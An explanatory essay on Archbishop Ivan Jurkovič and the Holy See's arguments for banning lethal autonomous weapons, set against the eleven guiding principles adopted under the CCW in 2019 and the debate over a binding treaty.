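# Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič on the 2019 guiding principles for autonomous weapons and a binding treaty

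## What are the eleven guiding principles, and what part did the Holy See have in the talks?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states have not settled on a single definition. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In November 2019 the parties to the treaty endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS.

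One of those parties is the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, a Slovenian who had entered the papal diplomatic service in 1984, represented it in Geneva at the time. Pope Francis named him Permanent Observer to the United Nations there on 13 February 2016 and appointed him nuncio, or papal ambassador, to Canada on 5 June 2021.

### The treaty and the expert group

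The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, while the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the parties that accept it. Protocol III, for example, restricts incendiary weapons. Supporters of a ban on LAWS often cite Protocol IV, in which states outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had fielded them, as the precedent for acting in advance.

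The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons*, described this as an absolute veto for every state. Acheson campaigns for a ban with the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, but the rule itself is not in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of national positions, put the number of parties at 125. Any agreement among them tends to be limited to what the most reluctant will accept.

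The Holy See is only an observer at the United Nations, where it can speak in the General Assembly but not vote, but it is a full member of the CCW, which the treaty calls a High Contracting Party. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for the November meeting lists it as one, with Jurkovič heading a delegation of three. Formally, he had the same power to block a decision as the ambassador of Russia or the United States. By not objecting, the Holy See was therefore among those that let the eleven principles through. However, joining a consensus is a weaker act than voting in favour, and a delegation can do it while thinking the text inadequate.

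Talks on LAWS began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the CCW parties' Fifth Review Conference replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, all CCW parties are members of the GGE, and other states, international organisations, academics and campaign groups may attend. The Holy See took part in all eight meetings on LAWS between 2014 and 2019, according to Human Rights Watch.

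### The text of the principles

The list opens with a preamble. In it the group affirmed that international law should guide its further work, in particular the UN Charter and international humanitarian law (IHL), along with "relevant ethical perspectives". IHL is the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It obliges fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take precautions. The group then affirmed the eleven points "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The full English text is in the account by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In paraphrase, the principles are these:

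- (a) IHL continues to apply in full to all weapons systems, including any LAWS that states may develop or use.
- (b) Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle.
- (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, above all IHL. It may take various forms and come at various stages of a weapon's life. Its proper quality and extent depend on such factors as the operational context and what the whole system can do.
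- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any new weapon that falls under the CCW, including by operating it within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) A state that develops or buys such systems should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists getting hold of them.
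- (g) Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider using the new technologies to help uphold IHL and their other legal obligations.
- (i) Those who draft policy should not anthropomorphise the technologies, that is, treat them as if they were human.
- (j) Talks and measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technology, or access to it.
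- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, because its purpose is to balance military necessity against humanitarian considerations.

The list has no legal force of its own. It is an annex to a meeting report, and no state has signed or ratified it. Some of its contents still bind states because they restate existing law. Principle (a) does this, as does principle (e), which closely follows the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Only three principles, (b), (d) and (e), use the word "must", and six others contain nothing stronger than "should".

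The words "without prejudice" allowed a government to accept the principles without changing its position on what should come next, whether it wanted a treaty or no new rules. The argument over whether the principles were enough therefore continued after their adoption.

France and Germany also promoted the principles outside the CCW. The British campaign group Article 36 (2019) noted that the two governments presented them under a "political declaration" of their Alliance for Multilateralism. A political declaration is a public commitment without legal obligation. Foreign ministers endorsed the declaration at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2019, seven weeks before the CCW parties dealt with the principles.

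### How the parties adopted them

The GGE agreed on ten of the eleven principles in 2018, calling them "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added one more, now principle (c), on human-machine interaction.

The parties gave the group seven days for 2019, three fewer than in earlier years. It met on 25–29 March and 20–21 August, and the chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal meetings in between. France and others complained that the informal meetings had no interpretation, so that delegations could not all attend or speak on equal terms.

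Most of the bargaining over principle (c) concerned the phrase "human control", which a majority of states used but which does not appear in the principle. The United States preferred "human judgement", and Acheson reported that France, Russia and the United Kingdom joined it in opposing any mention of human control in the new principle. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the group also dropped the phrase as a standalone term from its final report at American insistence. Everyone could accept "human-machine interaction". That term is broad enough to cover both a person who approves every strike and one who only programs the machine months earlier, and the principle sets no minimum level of interaction. Principle (d) does contain the word "control", in the older military expression "command and control".

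The August session was due to end on Wednesday the 21st, but delegates did not agree their report until 03:08 the next morning. They left two questions to the annual meeting of the parties in November: how many days the group should meet in the next two years, and whether it might "develop" parts of a framework for LAWS or only clarify and consider them. Russia resisted on both, arguing that the group could not change its own mandate and that the CCW's poor finances allowed only 20 days of meetings over two years. Nearly everybody else wanted 30.

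The annual meeting took place in Geneva on 13–15 November 2019. According to Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, delegates negotiated its final report behind closed doors, which was unusual for the CCW, and several governments objected. The United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the French edition of the official report, records that the parties endorsed the eleven principles and gave the GGE ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. They also asked it to agree on recommendations for clarifying, considering and developing parts of a "normative and operational framework" for LAWS, in time for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Russia thus got most of what it wanted on the schedule, but not the verb it wanted.

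The phrase "normative and operational framework" was deliberately ambiguous. "Normative" refers to rules and "operational" to military practice, but neither word settles whether the rules should be binding. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), which Gjorgjinski wrote a week before the November meeting, lists the options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct, better national reviews of new weapons, a compilation of existing law, or no new legal measures. A "framework" could be any of them. The Arms Control Association reported that the parties could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument.

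Jurkovič's delegation attended the November meeting, but the United Nations did not list the Holy See among the speakers in the opening exchange of views or the debate on autonomous weapons. The Holy See gave its views on other occasions, the earliest of them before Jurkovič arrived in Geneva.

### The Holy See's position from 2013 to 2016

Jurkovič's predecessor, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, raised the subject at the CCW on 14 November 2013, when the parties were deciding whether to hold talks on it. Most of his speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (Tomasi, 2013), was about armed drones. His most serious concern about autonomous weapons was that automated systems cannot make moral judgements over life and death, respect human rights or comply with the principle of humanity. He supported the proposal to open talks but did not ask for a particular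 outcome.

He went further at the first informal meeting, on 13 May 2014, where he said that well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. His central argument was that programming a weapon to obey the rules of distinction and proportionality would not be enough, because a human being would still have no meaningful part in the decision to kill. He thought such decisions call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. He also had practical worries that nobody could properly answer for a violation committed by an autonomous weapon, that governments would find war easier to start if their own soldiers were safe, and that others would copy these systems once the large powers had built them.

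Human Rights Watch dates the Holy See's call for a prohibition to this speech. The full text, in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*, doesn't contain the word "ban" or "prohibit". Tomasi said that states had to act before the technology advanced and spread, as they had done with the protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol is a ban, so Human Rights Watch's claim is a reasonable interpretation of the speech. Tomasi explicitly supported a prohibition in April 2015, when he told the second informal meeting that it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control, according to Vatican Radio's summary (2015).

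By the third meeting, in April 2016, Jurkovič had been in the post for two months. The Holy See submitted a working paper titled *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It defined LAWS as weapons "capable of identifying, selecting and triggering action on a target without human supervision". Many other delegations had used "human control" as their test. "Supervision" is arguably looser, since a person can supervise a process without directing each step. The definition does not specify how closely a person must watch or whether he or she must be able to intervene.

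Jurkovič presented the paper on 11 April, in an address recorded in Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* (2016). He argued mainly from history, saying that states had usually regulated weapons only after a catastrophe, but could still act first on LAWS. He cited nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines as examples. He warned that LAWS could help to hide who was responsible for a killing, that stockpiling them would erode trust between nations, and that they would be useless against terrorists who fight with rudimentary means and are ready to die. He ended by asking the CCW for a "courageous decision" to prohibit LAWS, as it had prohibited other weapons. The Review Conference he was appealing to met that December and created the GGE.

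## What did Jurkovič argue against autonomous weapons in March 2019?

Jurkovič addressed the Group of Governmental Experts on Tuesday 26 March 2019, in a debate on the challenges that lethal autonomous weapons systems pose to international humanitarian law. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists no other statement by the Holy See that week, including in the debates on human control that afternoon and policy options the next day. However, the list leaves out most speakers in the informal discussions on Thursday and Friday.

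Mauri, a legal scholar at the University of Florence, writes in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the UN's website did not carry the speech. He served on the Holy See's delegation to the GGE but wrote the article in his own name. He quotes two passages of the speech and summarises a third. A Catholic News Service report, carried by CatholicPhilly (2019), has three more direct quotations. These extracts contain four arguments, but some of the reasoning that connects them is reconstructed.

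### Moral judgement

Jurkovič's first argument was that a machine cannot take a human being's place in a decision to kill. He reasoned that such a decision calls for moral judgement, which includes knowing when to follow the purpose of a rule instead of its letter, and that a machine cannot grasp that purpose because it only executes its programming. He said that some tasks "cannot be limited to a set of pre-established rules", and that legal and ethical decisions often require interpretation "in order to save the spirit of the rules itself". The blunter statement that robots must not replace people who can deliberate is the news agency's summary of the Vatican's position.

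The United States had already offered an answer in its 2018 paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It described the task as making sure that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. On this account, the machine does not deliberate and does not need to, because the commander has already deliberated and the weapon carries out the commander's decision.

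That is a good answer for a weapon sent against a target that someone has picked. It is less convincing for striking targets that the operator "did not know of when he or she activated the weapon system", one of the three uses of autonomy in the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). In that case, the operator has decided to attack a kind of target without anyone deciding to attack the particular person struck. According to Mauri, the Holy See wants meaningful human control in each engagement. The two sides therefore disagree on whether a general intention formed beforehand amounts to a decision to kill the people killed in the attack.

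Better technology would answer only some of the objections to autonomous weapons. Mauri contrasts the Holy See's objection with a "technological objection" common among other critics, that today's systems are too unreliable to comply with IHL. He calls the technological objection "inevitably temporary" because it lapses once machines perform at least as well as people. Delegates made claims of both kinds in the session where Jurkovič spoke. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), one delegate said that a machine cannot currently replicate human understanding of a conflict, while another said without qualification that LAWS cannot respect ethical values.

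Jurkovič's point about the spirit of the rules is partly a claim about how well machines perform, and a future system might interpret rules in context as well as a careful officer does. But he had also told the GGE in November 2017 that a machine could never become "a truly morally responsible agent", and better performance would not refute that. The Church has kept to this view. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Pope Leo XIV's statement in his first encyclical, released that May, that lethal decisions "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes".

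### Responsibility and the foundation of law

Jurkovič also said that removing human agency is a problem for "the foundation of law, including international humanitarian law". He reasoned from what he called the "bedrock principle of legal systems", that the law treats a human being as a responsible subject, whom it can punish for wrongdoing and oblige to make amends. People can bear this responsibility because they are free and rational, and a machine is neither. If a machine decides to kill, there is no responsible subject for the law to punish or oblige to make amends.

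The extracts contain no battlefield example, so this one is hypothetical. An officer wants to use an armed drone to destroy an ammunition lorry on a country road. The proportionality rule obliges him to call off the attack if it becomes clear that civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. He judges that destroying the lorry justifies risking at most two civilians, programs that limit into the drone and launches it. The radio link then fails. The lorry breaks down, so the ammunition will no longer reach the front in time for the battle, and two villagers run up to pull the injured driver out.

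The drone's sensors count two civilians, which is within the limit, so it fires. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the officer set the limit for a situation in which the ammunition mattered more. A person watching the road would have to ask whether the lorry was still worth two lives. Tomasi (2014) had said in *Archbishop Tomasi* that this kind of weighing "is not reducible to technical matters of programming".

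An engineer could reply that the drone might also track the lorry's military value and lower the limit as that value falls. This is possible in principle, and every such improvement reduces the number of situations that the programmers failed to foresee. The Holy See would still object that the drone lacks mercy, whereas a soldier may spare someone he is entitled to attack. Mauri accepts that no law requires soldiers to do this, so the objection has moral force but little legal force. The Holy See would also object that there is no person who made the judgement at the time and can answer for it.

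Several governments denied that autonomous weapons leave IHL with nobody to bind, because it binds the people who deploy a weapon and regulates what they do with it. The United States took this position in the same debate when it presented *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), saying that existing IHL applies to the use of LAWS. In 2024 it still held that IHL "already provides the applicable framework". *Enhanced distinction* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), likewise called IHL a "robust and coherent system of regulation". The ICRC itself was more worried, and its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019), delivered that week, warned that a loss of human control over the use of force could have serious humanitarian consequences.

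The American reply is strong against the claim that nobody is responsible, because the officer in the example chose the weapon, the limit and the moment of launch, and principle (b) already keeps accountability with humans. The reply is weaker on criminal guilt, which usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. An officer who took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the rescuers has probably committed no crime. His state may owe compensation, but no individual is accountable for the judgement to fire, since no individual made it. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded "divergent views" on whether autonomy could lead to such an accountability gap.

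More predictable weapons would narrow the gap, since commanders could foresee more of their effects. Mauri says that the Holy See would object even if the law could assign responsibility correctly in every case. The argument from law would then depend heavily on the argument from moral judgement, because the complaint would be that no moral agent made the decision, whether or not a court could punish someone for it.

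### The case for precision

Other governments answered critics of LAWS by pointing to the results they expected. Acheson (2019), in *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, reported that the United Kingdom expected autonomous weapons to make more accurate decisions than humans, use smaller explosive charges and be more precise in cities. Russia said that they could "minimise the consequences of human failings". The United States argued that machines perform some functions better, and that less human involvement at the moment of attack would sometimes be more effective. Acheson recorded a different position from Israel, which wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

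*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a 2018 working paper from the United States, added that reducing civilian casualties serves the purposes of the CCW itself. This is the hardest reply for the Holy See to answer, because if autonomous drones killed fewer civilians on average than human pilots did, requiring a human to make every decision would lead to more civilian deaths. Neither account of Jurkovič's speech records an answer. His position implies that some decisions belong to human beings even when a machine would do less harm, which many people will find hard to accept.

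At the time, however, the claims about precision were largely predictions. Acheson objected that operators of remote weapons such as drones had already misread data and killed civilians, and that autonomous weapons would act too fast for anyone to correct them. The most concrete evidence any delegation offered that week was the test record of a radar that traces enemy mortar fire to its source. According to Digital Watch, which covered the session of 27 March, the radar located targets quite well but had trouble telling mortars from shells and sometimes gave false warnings.

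Some of the promised benefit also doesn't require the weapons that Jurkovič opposed. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists five ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians. Only one, automating the selection and engagement of targets, necessarily gives a machine part of the decision to strike. The others include munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves and better information about where civilians are. A military could adopt these and still leave the decision to a person.

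### The Martens Clause

In his third argument, Jurkovič asked how autonomous weapons could ever satisfy the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Those phrases come from the Martens Clause, which the Russian delegate Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 as a compromise in a dispute over civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under the clause, civilians and combatants keep the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. The CCW repeats the clause in its preamble.

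The clause was on that morning's agenda, and one of the guiding questions was what responsibility states, commanders and soldiers have under it when they use autonomous weapons. Jurkovič asked about the weapons themselves. In full, his argument would be that the clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with LAWS, and that it requires those who use force to act with humanity and conscience. A machine has neither, so a killing it decides on cannot meet the requirement.

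Taken literally, this invites the answer that the clause binds states and soldiers, and that an autonomous weapon needs a conscience no more than a rifle does. A greater difficulty is that the clause may not have the legal force to ban a weapon. Mauri, who is sympathetic to the Holy See, cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese and acknowledges that nobody has ever banned a weapon on the basis of the clause alone. Theodor Meron, another leading authority, thought that the clause could not outlaw a weapon by itself "except in extreme cases". Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, specialists in military law, say that the clause is meant to fill gaps in the law and that existing law already covers LAWS. Tyler Evans, the harshest critic Mauri discusses, thinks that campaigners use the clause only to spread fear.

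The clause still has some legal weight. Cassese thought it made customary rules easier to establish in IHL by requiring less evidence of what states do and giving more weight to what they believe the law demands. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2000. Mauri goes further, arguing that humanity and public conscience already prohibit autonomous killing, but he admits his reading is "far from being endorsed universally".

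Jurkovič did not go that far in the extracts. The critics have the better case if he meant that LAWS are already illegal, but their replies hardly affect his argument if he meant that states have reason to write new law. Brazil used the clause to support new law at the same session of the GGE, calling it "a most valuable guide for elaborating new law". After Jurkovič had left Geneva, the Holy See's representative Monsignor Putzer treated it as a guide to how states should act in the meantime. In Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021), he said that the clause implies a constant reference to the human person in developing and using weapons, even without specific rules.

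A change in public opinion might settle this argument, but better engineering would not. In the International Court of Justice's 1996 case on nuclear weapons, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen wrote that the principles behind the Martens Clause could justify a method of warfare in one age and prohibit it in another. If people came to accept autonomous weapons, perhaps because the weapons proved precise, public conscience would no longer count against them, and the Holy See would have to rely on the principle of humanity alone.

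### Peace, stability and precaution

The fourth argument, that these weapons pose serious risks to global peace and stability, has the weakest evidence because the claim is in the news agency's words. Jurkovič is quoted directly only on the remedy, saying that precaution and prevention are "of the utmost importance in our current endeavors". Precaution here means acting before a danger is certain, not the precautions that IHL requires in an attack.

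Earlier speeches fill in steps missing from the March 2019 argument. In April 2018, Jurkovič warned that allowing such weapons would undermine efforts to build peace through dialogue rather than an arms race, according to Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018). Tomasi had feared an irreversible change in the nature of warfare. If the harm would be grave and hard to undo, states should act before it happens. Jurkovič told the CCW parties in November 2018 that precaution and "a responsible attitude of prevention" were the only lasting options, Catholic News Agency reported.

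Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had argued in earlier sessions that it was premature to negotiate a treaty, or even a political declaration. The American papers on humanitarian benefits suggest a better reply, that restraint has risks too. If autonomy can protect civilians, a state that holds it back out of caution may let people die whom it could have saved. An appeal to precaution can't show which danger is greater. The Holy See also has to claim that an arms race would be worse and harder to reverse. That is a forecast about how governments behave, and the extracts contain no evidence on it. If anything, technical progress would make the forecast more worrying, since armies have more reason to buy and copy a weapon that works.

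## Did the Holy See find the principles insufficient, and why did it want a treaty?

Jurkovič wanted states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the guiding principles prohibit nothing. But no known record of the 2018 and 2019 talks quotes him or his delegation judging the principles themselves. The view that the Holy See found them insufficient is an inference from its call for a ban.

### The speech of November 2018

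Jurkovič repeated that call on 22 November 2018, at the annual meeting of the CCW parties. The GGE had agreed on the first ten principles that August. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) reports that the United States and Russia blocked a move towards binding restrictions at the same session, and the question went to the November meeting.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018) lists two statements by the Holy See, one in the general debate on 21 November and one the next day in the debate on the GGE's report. That report contained the ten principles, so Jurkovič had a clear opportunity to comment on them, but neither Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) nor Crux reports that he did.

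According to Crux, Jurkovič said that the wider range of proposals all recognised a need for a multilateral approach and for keeping "the human person at the heart of decisions" to use injurious or lethal force. He asked the parties for "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as they had prohibited other weapons. The reported passages do not contain the words "treaty" or "legally binding", but the CCW prohibits weapons only through its protocols, so he was asking for binding law. Crux offered the landmine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as precedents, but the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is a closer match because states made the other two agreements outside the CCW.

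He said a treaty was needed because LAWS would bring an arms race, more inequality and more instability, and because states had to act before the weapons became a normal part of war. He is not quoted on why a prohibition would prevent this better than principles would, but presumably a government that expects its rivals to build a weapon has little reason to hold back if the principles are not binding. A treaty would give it some assurance that its rivals were holding back too, provided that the main military powers joined.

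Jurkovič was reportedly satisfied with growing "interaction and convergence" among the parties on the ethical and legal aspects of LAWS, but this concerned the talks in 2018, a year before the parties endorsed the principles. The remark appears in an undated Catholic Focus report, which could give the impression that he was welcoming the principles in 2019. The report credits Vatican News and shares its wording with an article that Vatican News (2018) published that November, about a speech given the week before. The quoted words are a journalist's paraphrase. He could be pleased that delegations were moving closer together and still want a ban.

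The meeting ended at 11:55 p.m. on 23 November without a mandate to negotiate the treaty Jurkovič wanted and with less time for the GGE, as Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) reported.

### The meetings of August and November 2019

The Holy See is known to have spoken once at the GGE session of 20–21 August 2019, where delegates settled the final text of the principles. Reaching Critical Will lists it fourth among the speakers on the chair's draft recommendations for future work on 20 August. According to the log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019), it did not take part in that morning's debate on the draft conclusions. A comment on the principles was more likely in that debate, because the chair had proposed some points in an earlier draft of the conclusions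 as possible new principles. The Holy See is not listed on 21 August either, although the list gives no names for the last debate on the recommendations.

The only known account of what the Holy See said is half a sentence in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019), which Mary Wareham delivered for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She said that the Holy See and a dozen states had "referred to the need to address ethical and moral considerations". Wareham was complaining that the draft downplayed these considerations, and the Holy See may have made the same complaint. But according to Acheson's *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (2019), Russia spent that day trying to delete references to ethics and morality, so the Holy See may instead have been defending the existing references.

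The final report kept the reference to ethics, but Acheson (2019) pointed out in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that it did not mention human dignity or human rights. It is not certain that Jurkovič was the speaker. The United Nations lists him as head of a delegation that also included two diplomats, Mauro Cionini and Stefano Saldi, and a professor, Dominique Lambert.

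The Holy See attended the November 2019 meeting at which the parties endorsed the principles, but apparently said nothing in public. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) does not list it under any agenda item. Brazil, Chile, Pakistan and several other supporters of a ban repeated their position at the meeting, according to *Report on Activities*, which Wareham and Kantack (2020) compiled for the campaign. The Holy See may still have spoken in the closed negotiations on the final report.

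Archbishop Bernardito Auza, the Holy See's representative in New York, had also left out the subject a month earlier. His speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 18 October, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza* (Auza, 2019), was almost entirely about nuclear weapons. At least 41 states raised autonomous weapons in the committee that month.

Silence is weak evidence of approval or disapproval. The Holy See wanted a ban and the principles did not contain one, so it is safe to say that it wanted more than the principles. This does not mean that it thought them worthless or harmful, since it let them pass and may have considered them a useful first step. Vatican News reported that its representative expressed disappointment in December 2021, but this was with the outcome of that month's GGE meeting, and Jurkovič had left Geneva by then.

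### The options before the group

According to Digital Watch, the chair, Gjorgjinski, asked delegations in March 2019 to compare the advantages of the main options. The options in his later summary for the United Nations range from a binding instrument to no new legal measures, and they differ mainly in what a government would immediately have to change.

A legally binding instrument would create duties only for the states that joined it. It could be a CCW protocol or a separate treaty, and it could contain prohibitions, positive obligations or both. A prohibition would require states to give up the weapons it covered, while a positive obligation would require them to make sure that people kept a defined role in the use of force. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating an instrument to guarantee meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions (Human Rights Watch, 2020).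 Jurkovič asked for a prohibition, but the two approaches may have much the same effect, since a duty to keep control rules out weapons that nobody controls. Some delegations also wanted a moratorium on developing and using LAWS during the talks.

France and Germany had favoured a political declaration, which a state could disregard without breaking the law, though other governments could reproach it. The declaration they promoted through their Alliance for Multilateralism did little more than encourage states to promote the eleven principles worldwide and work on elaborating them. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes objected that relabelling the principles in this way let France and Germany say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, although the content of the principles had not changed. Ireland, Italy and Switzerland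 still supported a political declaration at the November meeting, so they presumably wanted something beyond the Alliance's declaration.

Work on existing law would add no new legal duties. States could improve their reviews of new weapons and tell one another how they conduct them. One proposal, new in 2019, was to compile the law that already applies and add examples of good practice, on the model of the 2008 Montreux Document on private military and security companies. If states took no new measures, each would keep applying its own understanding of IHL to autonomous weapons.

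Gjorgjinski noted that these options do not exclude one another. A state could accept the principles in 2019, endorse a declaration in 2020 and still press for a treaty. Campaigners feared that states would in practice settle for the weaker options instead of a treaty, and Wareham warned in August of "two more years of talk without concrete actions".

### The principles compared with a ban

The principles are worded as a step toward a policy, not as a finished one. Article 36 pointed out that the preamble describes them as a guide for the group's "continued work", and that principles (i) and (j) refer to "potential" policy measures. Even a government that fully agreed with the principles could therefore expect further work to follow. Three of them show how much the principles as a whole left undecided from the Holy See's point of view.

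Principle (b) keeps responsibility for the use of weapons with humans. Jurkovič would have had little objection to it, because he had himself argued that only a free and rational being can be responsible. But the principle is about who answers for an attack, and he was also concerned with who decides on it. In the example of the drone and the ammunition lorry, a government could hold the officer accountable and truthfully say it had followed principle (b). A treaty banning attacks without human supervision would have required the drone not to fire once the radio link failed.

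Article 36 thinks principle (b) is useful but should not need stating. It worries more that an army could give a system so much freedom that the commander stays formally accountable for results he is not reasonably responsible for. Over time, accountability and responsibility might spread through the organisation until "neither really fall anywhere at all". Moyes thought British and Australian working papers pointed in this direction.

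The group also criticises opponents of autonomous weapons who argue that a machine could not apply the proportionality rule. It says they treat the rule as the machine's duty, when it is a duty of the people who use the machine. Jurkovič's question about the Martens Clause is open to the same criticism.

Principle (c), on human-machine interaction, comes closest to what the Holy See wanted, since it concerns what people do when they use a weapon. Article 36 welcomes its link between human involvement and obedience to the law, but calls it "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Under the principle, for instance, the extent of the interaction should depend on the "operational context", which Moyes observes could mean the circumstances of a particular attack or merely the fact that a system will be used at sea. The officer in the example did interact with the drone when he programmed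 it, but principle (c) does not make clear whether that was enough.

A ban would have to make clear which weapons it covers, and that would be difficult to draft. The Holy See's 2016 working paper defined LAWS by the absence of "human supervision". According to Gjorgjinski's summary, delegations disagreed on whether anyone needs to supervise a weapon in real time. Some pointed out that many weapons already in service do not allow it, and others said that there is always a point after which nobody can intervene. If supervision must be in real time, the Holy See's definition could cover some weapons that armies already own. But a ban using that definition might allow a drone that has lost its radio link if it is enough that an officer supervised it until then. A treaty would settle the question only if it specified which reading applies.

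Principle (k) describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" because the convention seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Article 36 notes that this is not the same as calling it the appropriate forum, and doubts that the CCW's way of working can produce a meaningful result. Jurkovič asked the CCW for the ban in November 2018, so he seems to have had more confidence in it, at least then.

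Principle (k)'s reference to balance fits his position less well. If letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, no military advantage can make up for it. States reached a similar conclusion in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and a commander bound by it may not use such a laser, however useful it would be. A ban on LAWS would likewise settle the balance in advance, whereas principle (k) leaves states to keep arguing over it.

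### Supporters and opponents of a treaty

Campaigners counted the Holy See among the supporters of a ban throughout 2019. On 19 August, Human Rights Watch's *'Killer Robots': Russia, US Oppose Treaty Negotiations* (2019) listed 28 countries that supported one. Jordan joined them two days later and Namibia on 24 October, bringing the total to 30. Wareham and Kantack date the Holy See's support to Tomasi's speech of 13 May 2014, the same day they give for Ecuador and Egypt. Only Pakistan had backed a ban earlier. Even if Tomasi's explicit call of April 2015 is the better date, the Holy See was among the first seven.

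Half of the 30 were Latin American countries, and Austria and the Holy See were the only two in Europe. China was on the list but wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Some of the others had no say in the CCW's decisions, including Egypt, which had signed the convention without becoming a party, and Ghana, which had not signed it.

Thirty governments wanting a ban is less than a quarter of the number of CCW parties, yet Human Rights Watch also said that most governments wanted to negotiate a treaty. Both claims can be true because a government can support a binding treaty without wanting to ban every fully autonomous weapon. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 member states, had called for a binding instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations", according to Human Rights Watch's survey of national positions.

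Wareham and Kantack name eight states that opposed new international law: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the GGE's March session, the United Kingdom and others called treaty negotiations premature. In November, Russia and the United States also opposed a political declaration, arguing that existing law was sufficient.

The objection that a treaty was premature had some basis. Delegations had not agreed on a definition of LAWS, and many regarded autonomy as a matter of degree, with no clear point at which a weapon becomes fully autonomous. It is hard to ban weapons without defining them. However, negotiators can work on a definition while they draft a treaty, and these talks were already in their sixth year. Human Rights Watch suspected that governments investing in such weapons wanted "to buy time".

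The claim that existing law is enough is weaker, because delegations disagreed about what that law requires of a person who uses an autonomous weapon. Acheson made the related point that governments that say they want better implementation of international humanitarian law should not object when others try to spell out what it requires.

The best argument for the principles was that every party had accepted them, including Russia and the United States. Gjorgjinski thought this gave them "potential normative value", meaning they might become rules. He found that most of the group's new conclusions corresponded to one of the principles, so states could build on the list point by point. ICRC's *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019) also welcomed the GGE's report, and Human Rights Watch itself saw principle (c) as a sign of wide agreement on human control. The UN's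 disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the principles in October but added that "more work remains to be done" to keep humans in control of the use of force, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Russia and the United States had at least accepted the principles, whereas a treaty they refused to join would do little to stop the arms race that Jurkovič feared. But they had helped to keep the words "human control" out of the principles, and little in the text would oblige them to change any weapon they were building.

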